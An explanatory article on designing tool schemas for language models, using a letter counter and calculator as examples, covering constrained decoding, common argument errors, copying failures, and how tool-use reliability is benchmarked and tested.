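Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists four usual parts of a schema. The "type" field gives the kind of value, such as text or a whole number. The "properties" field names the parameters, "required" lists those the model must fill in, and "additionalProperties", when set to false, rules out any others. A developer can also use "enum" to restrict a parameter to a list of allowed values, and can add a description to each parameter.

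Software can check types, required parameters and allowed values. A description is text for the model to read, so any rules in it are enforced only if the tool's own code checks them.

Here is a poor schema for a letter counter. Suppose the code behind it simply runs Python's count function.

```json
{
  "name": "count",
  "description": "Counts letters",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
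    "properties": {
      "input":  {"type": "string"},
      "target": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

A better one is longer, mostly because of the descriptions:

```json
{
  "name": "count_letter",
  "description": "Counts how often one letter occurs in a text.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The text exactly as the user wrote it, with any misspellings"
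      },
      "letter": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A single letter without spaces, such as r"
      },
      "match": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["any_form", "exact"],
        "description": "any_form counts E, e and é together. Use exact if the user asks about capitals or accents"
      }
    },
    "required": ["text", "letter", "match"],
    "additionalProperties": false
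  }
}
```

Suppose the code behind this version also handles capitals and accents and checks that "letter" is a single character. The two tools then give different results:

| Call | Poor tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| m in "Mammal" | 2 | 3 |
| e in "résumé" | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| r in "strawberry", with a space before the r | 0 | Error: give one letter |
| "strawberry" with no letter | 11 | Error: letter missing |

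The poor tool can give two answers for "résumé" because computers can store é either as one character or as a plain e followed by an accent. The 11 appears if the code replaces the missing letter with an empty string, which Python counts once before each of the ten letters and once after the last. The better tool still has flaws. In Spanish, ñ is a separate letter, so someone who asks for the n's in "mañana" probably wants 1, but "any_form" would return 2.

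### Percentages, powers and rounding

Calculators usually take the whole expression as one piece of text, so a schema can check very little of it. Suppose a developer describes the parameter only as "expression", runs it as Python and rounds every result to two decimal places, as the calculator in *Toolformer* did. A model could then easily write calls like these:

| Question | Expression | Result | Better expression | Result |
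|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | `15 % 80` | 15 | `(15/100) * 80` | 12 |
| What is 2 to the power of 10? | `2^10` | 8 | `2**10` | 1024 |
| What is the average of 4, 8 and 12? | `4 + 8 + 12 / 3` | 16 | `(4 + 8 + 12) / 3` | 8 |
| How many metres are 3 km and 500 m? | `3 + 500` | 503 | `3000 + 500` | 3500 |
| What is 1/300 of 90,000? | `1/300`, then the result × 90000 | 0 | `90000 / 300` | 300 |

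In Python, the percent sign gives the remainder of a division, and the caret compares two numbers bit by bit. The last error comes from rounding 1/300 to 0.00 before the second call.

A better schema has two parameters. The description of the first, "expression", could read: "Numbers, + - * / ** and parentheses only. Write 15% as (15/100). Convert all amounts to one unit. Put a sum in parentheses before dividing it." The second, "decimal_places", is a whole number or null. The code rounds only the result it returns, and a model that needs that result for another step can set "decimal_places" to null to leave it unrounded.

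The code can also reject percent signs and carets, which stops the first two errors even if the model doesn't follow the description. It can't detect the wrong average or the mixed units, because both expressions are valid arithmetic. The description makes those two errors less likely but can't prevent them.

### Worked examples in the definition

Sample calls can show a model conventions that are hard to describe. Anthropic's November 2025 article gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets. The schema defines the due date as text, which leaves open whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". It also can't specify when to fill in the optional contact details. Three sample calls show which date format to use and when to include contact details, since the urgent ticket has them in full and the minor ones leave them out.

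In Anthropic's internal tests, such examples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on "complex parameter handling". The article doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were. It recommends one to five examples per tool and expects little benefit for simple tools with a single obvious parameter. A letter counter therefore probably doesn't need any. For a calculator, two short ones would cover percentages and averages:

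```json
"input_examples": [
  {"expression": "(15/100) * 80", "decimal_places": null},
  {"expression": "(4 + 8 + 12) / 3", "decimal_places": 2}
]
```

According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, each example must fit the schema, or the request returns an error. Examples also add tokens to every request.

Models don't always copy an example's format without being told to. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), models wrote "Paris" for a weather tool whose definition gave "City, Country" as the pattern. Telling them to use exactly the same format as the examples led them to write "Paris, France" and significantly reduced such errors.

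### Forcing a call to fit the schema

Without enforcement, a model may send "2" as text instead of the number 2, or leave out a required parameter. Constrained decoding prevents both errors. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system chooses the next token only from those the schema allows. Suppose the model has written `"decimal_places":` and its most likely next token is a quotation mark, which would begin a text value. The schema allows only a whole number or null there, so the system blocks the quotation mark and the model writes 2.

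Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that a developer turns on strict mode by adding "strict": true to the tool definition. OpenAI offers the same setting. Both companies support only part of the JSON Schema standard, so the tool's code should still check details such as the length of "letter".

Constrained decoding fixes format errors very well. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks. All of their outputs fit the schema with constrained decoding, compared with 79% to 100% without it. Two models that had written a receipt price as text, "4.98" or "$4.98", correctly wrote it as the number 4.98 under constrained decoding.

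The schema did not supply missing content. When a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model called only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured form and correctness separately on a standard set of function-calling questions. A call was correct if it had the expected function and arguments.

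| Model | Valid form | Valid form, constrained | Correct | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The two models that already wrote valid calls gained nothing. Qwen3-8B probably gained because some of its calls had the right content in a format the checker couldn't parse.

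Constrained decoding can also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion weights turn 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. Every call fitted the schema, whether the system enforced the format or the prompt only specified it. But enforcement reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the user wanted a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

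Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, so the loss may come from something specific to that field. Verma's results suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. On GSM8K, the school math set, forcing answers into JSON lowered the score by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with only asking for JSON. The same Llama model did no worse on the function calls, perhaps because a call mostly requires copying values rather than working out an answer. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely first and applying the constraint only to the final output. These were all small models, and large commercial ones may lose less.

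### Which argument errors remain

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted failed arguments into five kinds by reading records of a model's tool calls. Applied to the two tools here, they look like this:

| Kind of error | Example | Does constrained decoding prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No letter given | Yes, if the parameter is required |
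| Redundant information | Rounding to a whole number when nobody asked | No |
| Invented parameter name | "character" instead of "letter" | Yes |
| Deviation from the task | "blueberry" instead of "strawberry" | No |
| Mismatch with the specification | "the letter r" instead of "r" | Only for types and allowed values |

The errors it can't prevent seem to be the common ones. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that generates test scenarios from tool specifications. Only 42% of its records had entirely correct arguments. Among the faulty records, the main fault was a wrong value in 223, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong parameter name in 11. Optional parameters with unclear meanings caused particular trouble, which is a reason to leave them out of a simple tool.

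Missing parameters are still a problem when schemas are complicated. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level. Constrained decoding would prevent this, but the model might then guess the missing value.

A tool can prevent some invented inputs by accepting only values from a list. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory assistant that had to look up faults at the bonding station. The station's identifier was S4, but the model searched for "BOND-1", found no records and reported that quality was excellent. In a test of 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers when it could write any text and none when it had to choose from a list, though it could still have chosen the wrong station.

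Rules written only in descriptions are less dependable. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, Skripko (2025) put one format rule into a parameter description in each of 750 tests, and no model followed the rule in more than 80% of them. The scores are lower than they would be on typical tools because the tests leave out the easiest rules, such as writing everything in capitals, which models followed 90% to 100% of the time.

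Rules about how often a letter may occur were among the hardest to follow. Claude Opus 4.1 followed 28% of them without extended reasoning and 54% with it, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed 36%. A tool's description should therefore never require the model to do the kind of work the tool exists for. If a spelling tool needs text without spaces or hyphens, its code should remove them.

A harness can also check whether values make sense. *Gecko* (2026) uses a second language model for this and instructs it, for example, to check that an interest rate lies between 0 and 1. That check would catch a rate of 5 where the user meant 5%, but not 0.06 where the user meant 0.05.

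### Copying the text or the numbers

Even with a perfect schema, the model has to copy the input into the tool call. This is easy for "strawberry", but even leading models can fail on long inputs. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three made mistakes on many inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%.

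The strings were deliberately repetitive, and Wen and colleagues explain the errors by how models copy. A model could track its position and fetch the 57th symbol after the 56th. Or it could search the original for the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever follows them. The second method works well on ordinary text, but in a repetitive string the same sequence occurs in many places, so the model can continue from the wrong one. Their experiments suggest that models mix the two methods. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) supports this, since leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repeated characters. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 112 of the repetitive strings but for none of the random ones.

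Such failures raise no error. In the tool calls that Dai and Fan tested, one model left out 50 to 200 of the identical items and the other added as many as 475.

Code interpreters have the same weakness when the data is in the prompt. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open-weight models lists of numbers with 20 decimal places to copy into Python code. With 100 numbers, about 41% of the programs contained every number. With 300 or 500, none of the 4,400 programs contained them all. Some of these failures may be due to output limits, but a program with missing numbers can still run and print a total.

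Dai and Fan address this by passing a reference instead of the text. The harness could store the user's essay under a name such as "message_7", and the letter counter would accept that name and read the stored text. The model then copies only a few tokens, however long the essay is. When the question is about a single word, it is simpler to pass the word directly as an ordinary parameter.

### An exact answer to the wrong calculation

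Suppose a user asks, "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" A model might try to add 20% to the sale price by calling the calculator with `80 * 1.2`. The calculator correctly returns 96, but the expression is wrong. The sale price is 80% of the original, so the correct expression is `80 / 0.8`, which gives an original price of $100.

A schema would not help here because both expressions have the same form. The call succeeds and the answer looks plausible, perhaps more so because it came from a calculator. Exact arithmetic does little to help a model that uses it badly, and Llama 3.2's failures with a working calculator are an extreme case of this.

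A developer could move this step into code too, with a tool that takes a sale price and a discount and returns the original price. The model would then have to choose this tool over one that applies a discount. It would also need many more tools to cover other kinds of problem, and would still have to match each question to the right one.

### Narrow tools and code interpreters

A letter counter is easy to test and hard to misuse, but it is no help if the next question is about reversing a word. A code interpreter can do all of these in a line:

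| Task | Python | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse "strawberry" | `"strawberry"[::-1]` | yrrebwarts |
| Sort its letters | `"".join(sorted("strawberry"))` | aberrrstwy |
| Find the positions of r | `[i + 1 for i, c in enumerate("strawberry") if c == "r"]` | [3, 8, 9] |

The third line is easy to get wrong. Python numbers positions from 0, so a model that forgets the "+ 1" gets 2, 7 and 8. The developer of a narrow tool can fix this once, whereas a model has to get it right in every program it writes.

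A compromise is a single spelling tool with an "operation" parameter that can be "count", "positions", "reverse" or "sort". This covers the common questions without the model writing code. However, counting needs a letter and reversing doesn't, so the letter has to be an optional parameter that only some operations require, and models handle such parameters less well.

OpenAI supports function tools, which have a schema, and custom tools, which accept free text. Free text suits a code interpreter because a program inside JSON needs extra backslashes before its quotation marks.

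Running code that a model has written also takes more care. The developer has to isolate it from private files and passwords, usually block network access, and limit its running time and memory. A calculator needs the same precautions if it passes its input to Python's eval function, which runs any Python expression, including one that deletes files. A safe calculator accepts only numbers, operators and parentheses. It should also limit the size of the result, since `9**9**9` has about 370 million digits.

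### Returning a count or the letters

The shortest useful result is the number 3, but a few more tokens can expose a mistake:

```json
{"text": "strawberry", "letter": "r", "count": 3, "positions": [3, 8, 9]}
```

Gradio's letter counter silently substitutes "strawberry" when a model leaves the word out, which repeating the inputs in the result would have revealed. A calculator could similarly return the expression with its parentheses filled in, such as "4 + 8 + (12 / 3) = 16", so that the model might notice that only the 12 was divided by 3. Anthropic advises developers to document the format of results when code written by the model will process them. Error messages should explain what was wrong and how to fix it, for example "letter must be one character, without spaces".

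Another design returns the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" and leaves the counting to the model. Its supporters call this a "zoom" tool, because some models can already enlarge part of an image to examine it. They argue that tokens are an efficient way to read most text, so a model should get individual letters only when it needs them. Models can process single-letter tokens, and the same tool would work for counting letters, finding their positions and answering many questions that developers didn't foresee.

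Critics accept that spelling out a word works for "strawberry" but deny that it is a general solution. A question about r's makes it obvious what to look at, but many other judgements don't. Whether "read" and "bead" rhyme well enough for a poem, for example, depends on their sound, and spelling them out doesn't settle it. A rhyming dictionary would help, but only because people have already compiled one. Supporters reply that tokens don't cause this problem, since the text never contained the pronunciation. Critics answer that English spelling still reveals a good deal about pronunciation, and that a model needs to learn such patterns across its whole vocabulary, which it can't do by looking up one word at a time.

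The rhyme objection limits what a zoom tool can do, but it isn't a reason to avoid one for spelling. A more practical problem is that capable models can often spell the word already, as ChatGPT's voice mode did with "seventeen", so the tool would only repeat a step the model gets right. For counting, it is better for the tool to return the count. Separated letters are more useful for rare words that the model can't spell, and for questions such as whether a word contains a double letter. Numbering the letters, as in "1 s, 2 t, 3 r", uses more tokens but also gives the model each letter's position.

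## How is the reliability of tool use tested?

Most tests of tool use examine the calls a model makes. The best known, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, checks whether the model calls a tool when it should, picks the right one and fills in the right arguments. A good score on such a test doesn't prove that the tool improved any answers, because the model might have been right without it. A developer can find that out only by running the same questions with and without the tool, preferably several times.

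### Four things to score

Suppose an assistant has a letter counter, a calculator and a code interpreter, and a user asks how many r's are in "strawberry". A test can score four parts of the response:

| What to score | How | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model calls a tool | Compare with a label for whether the question needs one | This model may not need the tool |
| Which tool it calls | Compare with the expected tool | The code interpreter would also return 3 |
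| The arguments | Compare with a list of accepted values | Equally good values that aren't on the list |
| The final answer | Compare with the known answer, 3 | The model may have got 3 by luck, or without the tool |

The four scores can differ for the same response. A model might call the letter counter correctly, get 3 and report 2, which fails only the answer score, or it might guess 3 without calling the counter and pass only that score.

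*PluginEval* (2026) combines the first three. A request that needs tools counts as a success only if the model calls every required tool with all arguments correct. It also sorts failures into missed tools, wrong arguments and unneeded calls. This is more useful to a developer than a single percentage because each kind of failure has a different remedy.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks a call

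*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that most researchers use to compare models' tool calls. According to the project's page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the first version had single requests that needed one or more calls, the second added functions from companies and open-source developers, and the third added conversations of several turns.

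For single requests, the checker splits a call into its parts and compares the function name, parameter names, types and values with the accepted ones. For example, a call that should give a triangle a base of 10 and a height of 5 can list the two parameters in either order, but it fails if it gives the base as the text "ten". The checker never runs the tool, which Patil and colleagues say lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions.

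This method suits tools with several short parameters better than a calculator, which takes the whole expression as one piece of text. If the list of accepted values contains only `347 * 286`, the checker rejects `286 * 347`. Running the call avoids this, since both expressions return 99242. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a separate testing package, describes running the call as another way to score single requests. But running the call can miss errors, because a model that enters `2 + 2` when the question was 2 × 2 still gets the right result.

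In conversations of several turns, the calls act on simulated systems, such as a set of files. After each turn, the checker compares the state of the system with the expected state. Calls that only read information don't change the state, so the checker confirms that the model made the necessary ones and allows extra steps. A turn fails if it takes more than 20 steps. Some conversations leave out a function or information that the model needs, to test whether it detects the gap.

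According to *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a turn in these conversations that has expected tool calls fails at once if the model makes no readable call, whatever its text reply contains. A model that correctly worked out a sum without calling the calculator would therefore fail a turn that expected a calculator call.

### Version 4 and recent scores

Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. The web-search questions are asked with and without the short previews that search engines show. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 57.0% with previews and 36.0% without them. The memory questions require a model to store facts and retrieve them later. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) notes that the same 131 memory questions are repeated with three kinds of storage, so the tests are less varied than their number suggests.

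EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the weights in the overall score. In October 2026, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, published results for three leading models from late 2025 and for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model:

| Part of the test | Weight | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 7.0% |
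| Memory | 20% | 45.8% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 17.6% |
| Several turns | 30% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 60.8% | 35.4% |
| Single requests, original set | 10% | 81.9% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Single requests, contributed functions | 10% | 70.4% | 81.1% | 83.1% | 80.9% |
| Irrelevant tools | 10% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 85.6% | 77.2% |
| Overall | | 62.9% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 40.4% |

Web search, memory and long conversations make up 70% of the overall score, but using a letter counter requires none of them. The single requests are closer to that task, and on those the small model does about as well as the leading ones and beats GPT-5.2 by 8 to 11 points. That lead seems unlikely to reflect a real difference in skill, and formatting may explain part of it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared two ways of writing calls and found that one scored 14 points lower on requests that needed several calls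 at once, mostly because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks incorrectly.

### Tests of the decision to call

In BFCL's irrelevant-tool test, none of the available tools suits the request, so any call is an error. In April 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported that leading models averaged 80.2% on this test and open-weight models 62.5%. The leading models therefore made a wrong call about one time in five. The three leading models in Dong and colleagues' table scored higher, at 86% to 89%, perhaps because the two studies used different models or settings.

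Models may call irrelevant tools because the tools' wording is similar to the request. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" called a tool named lawsuit_search. Three fine-tuned models made 6, 11 and 17 such errors in 240 tries, and in these cases the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. Similar wording may be a simpler explanation than the one suggested by Zeng and colleagues, that models call irrelevant tools to make up for gaps in their reasoning.

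A model can also score high on this test because it rarely calls any tool. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested a version of Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in mathematical proofs. It scored 95.8% on irrelevant tools but only 10.8% on simple Python function calls. After training on 100 examples of tool use, it scored 93.5% on the simple calls, but its score on irrelevant tools fell to 21.7%. Each score is hard to interpret without the other. BFCL includes a small counterpart set of requests where the model should call a tool, but leaves it out of the overall score.

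The test also accepts a reply that only explains why the tool is irrelevant, even if the model could have answered the question. It doesn't cover cases where a tool is relevant but unnecessary, such as a calculator for 12 + 7.

Two other benchmarks test the decision to use a tool in more detail. *MetaTool*, from 2023, asked models whether they needed a tool for a request, then had them choose from a list that sometimes didn't include a suitable one. The first question relies on a model's self-report, and Cheng and colleagues later found that such reports only weakly match a model's actual need. *When2Call*, from 2025, added cases in which the right response is neither a tool call nor an answer. If a user asks "How many r's are in this word?" without giving a word, the model should ask for it. If no tool can do the job, the model should say so.

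### When the checker is wrong

A benchmark's verdict can itself be mistaken. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 test runs from four benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them:

| Benchmark | How it decides | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench (retail) | Final database and required text | 112 | 9.8% |
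| MCP-Atlas | A language model checks the answer's claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL version 4 | Structure of calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges the whole run | 95 | 30.5% |

One of the errors involved simple addition. A user wanted to cancel two reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the model correctly answered $708. The checker failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another case, a user wanted to return two orders, but the model transferred the user to a person without making the return. The model passed because the database was unchanged, as the checker expected.

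BFCL's checker sometimes rejected runs over punctuation or system details unrelated to the request. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on routing requests between models, also lists correct calls with nested arguments that BFCL's structure checker rejected. When the error rate is around 20%, a gap of a few points between two models on BFCL is weak evidence that one is better. But Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed runs from only one model per benchmark, and they were introducing their own benchmark.

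MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench connect models to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, so their tasks are closer to real use than tasks with simulated functions. But many of the tasks have no single correct result, so a language model has to judge them. LiveMCPBench's default software has one model write the criteria for each task and then apply them, and both steps can vary between runs. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

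That is slightly more than the standard deviation of 4.7 points expected if each task independently had a 69% chance of success. The result of one run is therefore a poor predictor of the next. The model's behaviour also changed between runs, so the judge doesn't account for all of the variation. Spelling and arithmetic mostly avoid this problem because ordinary code can check the answers.

### Succeeding every time

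An average success rate can hide how often a user would see a failure. *tau-bench*, from 2024, made this point with a stricter measure, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Its tasks are conversations with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and the model has to use tools to change a database correctly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. At 90% per attempt, eight in a row have a chance of

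0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

To estimate this for a real model, the tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate for eight in a row is C(9, 8) / C(10, 8) = 9/45, or 20%. Over many tasks with a true success rate of 90%, the estimates average 43%, which is the true chance of eight successes in a row. The average is higher than 20% because about 35% of these tasks succeed in all ten runs and get an estimate of 100%.

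The figure of 43% assumes that every task is equally hard. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the average is still 90%, but so is the chance that a randomly chosen task succeeds eight times in a row. Developers can find and fix the fault more easily in a letter counter that fails on every word with an accent than in one that fails at random on a tenth of all words.

Dong and colleagues report average success rates of 80.0% for GPT-5.2, 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on tau²-bench, the benchmark's successor, which adds a telecom section. If a model had the same 85% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 27% of tasks eight times in a row. The averages alone can't show whether the real figure is close to that.

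Reliability also depends on the tools. Dong and colleagues replayed tasks from nine benchmarks and found that 24,510 of 177,700 tool results, or 14%, were errors. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds noise to tau²-bench's tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with faulty tool results and to 72% with difficult simulated users. A calculator on the developer's own machine should almost never time out, but it will still return errors when a model sends it a bad expression. A test should therefore include some errors and check whether the model corrects its call.

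### Right answers that didn't need the tool

A model can answer correctly after a tool call that didn't help. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether tools were responsible for correct answers from DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two models that answer questions about images. Both can write code to crop an image, enlarge it or calculate something from it. In one example, the model was asked what material a glove was made of. It wrote code that only reloaded the same image, then answered. A model without tools got the question right on its first try.

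Guo and colleagues ran both models again with instructions not to use code. For the questions on which a model had originally called a tool, they compared the two results:

| Result on questions with a tool call | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the tool | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without the tool | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |

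More than half of the calls were on questions the model could answer without the tool, and the tool's gains and losses almost cancelled out. In another test, the researchers kept each model's calls but blanked out the results. DeepEyesV2's score on a set of chart questions fell only from 88.1% to 87.1%, so its answers seldom depended on what the code returned.

Mathematics was an exception for Thyme. Of its 123 tool calls on mathematical questions, 22.0% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 3.3% turned a right answer into a wrong one. For DeepEyesV2, the two rates were nearly equal, at 11.4% and 11.6%.

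Both models in the study had learned to work with tools, so forbidding tools may have lowered their unaided scores and made the tools look better than they were. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, and a second run with the tool would have shown how many. The study tested only two fairly small models, and only on images. A model can often see the answer in an image directly, so a tool has less to offer there than an exact calculator does on a 20-digit product.

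The method is useful for any tool, though. To measure what a tool contributed, researchers need to compare results with and without it, using the same model, questions and settings, because logged successful calls and a high score with the tool aren't enough to establish its contribution.

### A test plan for a letter counter or calculator

A developer can build such a test in a day or so, because code can generate the questions and check the answers. It needs three sets of questions:

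| Set | Questions | Letter counter | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact work | 300 | How many e's are in "beekeeper"? | What is 347 × 286? |
| Same subject, no exact work | 300 | Which letter comes after q? | What is a prime number? |
| Ordinary requests | 1,000 | What is the capital of Australia? | What is the capital of Australia? |

The first set should resemble what users ask, including capital letters, accented letters, misspellings and questions inside longer messages. The second and third sets are there because some models, when given a tool they don't need, get questions wrong that they would otherwise answer correctly.

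The model answers every question both without the tool and with it available. For the first set, a third condition requires the model to call the tool, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, to distinguish a model that can't use the tool from one that can but doesn't. The condition without the tool should have a generous limit on output tokens and the best available prompt, such as an instruction to spell out the word with a running total. Otherwise, the test could exaggerate the tool's benefit.

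Ten runs per condition on the first set are enough to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row. Five of the ten unaided runs can show which questions the model needs help with, and the other five can measure its unaided score. Using the same runs for both would make the tool look better on hard questions than it is. Two runs are enough for the other sets.

The harness should save every call, result and answer, so that the developer can count each kind of error separately:

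| What the log shows | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer without a call, but right when a call is required | Missed call |
| Call on a question the model reliably gets right unaided | Unneeded call |
| Call to the calculator for a letter question | Wrong tool |
| Call with "beekeper" instead of "beekeeper" | Wrong argument |
| Tool returns 5, model answers 4 | Misread result |
| Model replies that it can only count letters | Answer lost because of the tool |

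The answer check should also be tested. If the correct answer is 5, a check that only looks for "5" in the reply would accept "15", and one that requires the digit would reject "five". Reading 50 verdicts by hand should reveal most such faults.

For each condition, the developer should also record input tokens, cached tokens, output tokens and the time to a complete answer. The median time describes a typical request, and the slowest 5% show how long delays can get. The whole plan requires 14,200 answers. At 1,000 input and 100 output tokens per request, with a second request for each tool call, it would cost roughly $60 on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

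### How many trials are enough?

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, a score of 86.1% on 40 questions has a 95% margin of error of ±10.7 points, compared with ±4.6 points on all 309 questions. Scores can also change when the same test is repeated. *PROOF-Gen* ran parts of BFCL three times, and scores on groups of 60 tasks shifted by up to 3.3 points, only because the software that runs the model doesn't always produce the same output.

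Testing the same questions with and without the tool measures its effect more precisely than testing two separate samples. If the tool corrects 40 of 300 answers and spoils 10, the net gain is 30 answers, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The 250 questions with the same result both times add little to the uncertainty.

Proving that failures are rare takes more trials than most people expect. If a tool setup fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 trials this is still 37%, so a perfect score on 100 questions is quite compatible with a 1% failure rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough trials to push that chance below 5%:

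0.99ⁿ < 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299

The first set has 300 questions because 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. A shortcut for finding this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials without a failure, so 3,000 such trials support a claim of under 0.1%. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires 473 trials instead of 299.

The same rule gives the figure of 1,000 ordinary requests. In the earlier example of an assistant that rarely used its letter counter, losing 0.3% of the other answers cancelled the tool's benefit. To rule out a loss that large, a test needs about 1,000 ordinary requests with no answer lost because of the tool.

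The trials have to be different questions, drawn at random from the kind of question the claim covers. Asking about "strawberry" 300 times shows only that the model is reliable on "strawberry". For the same reason, running 300 questions ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials. A random sample can also miss a rare failure that an exhaustive test like Sato's zero-error horizon would find. The result applies only to the model, prompt and tool definition tested, so the developer needs to repeat the test when any of them changes.
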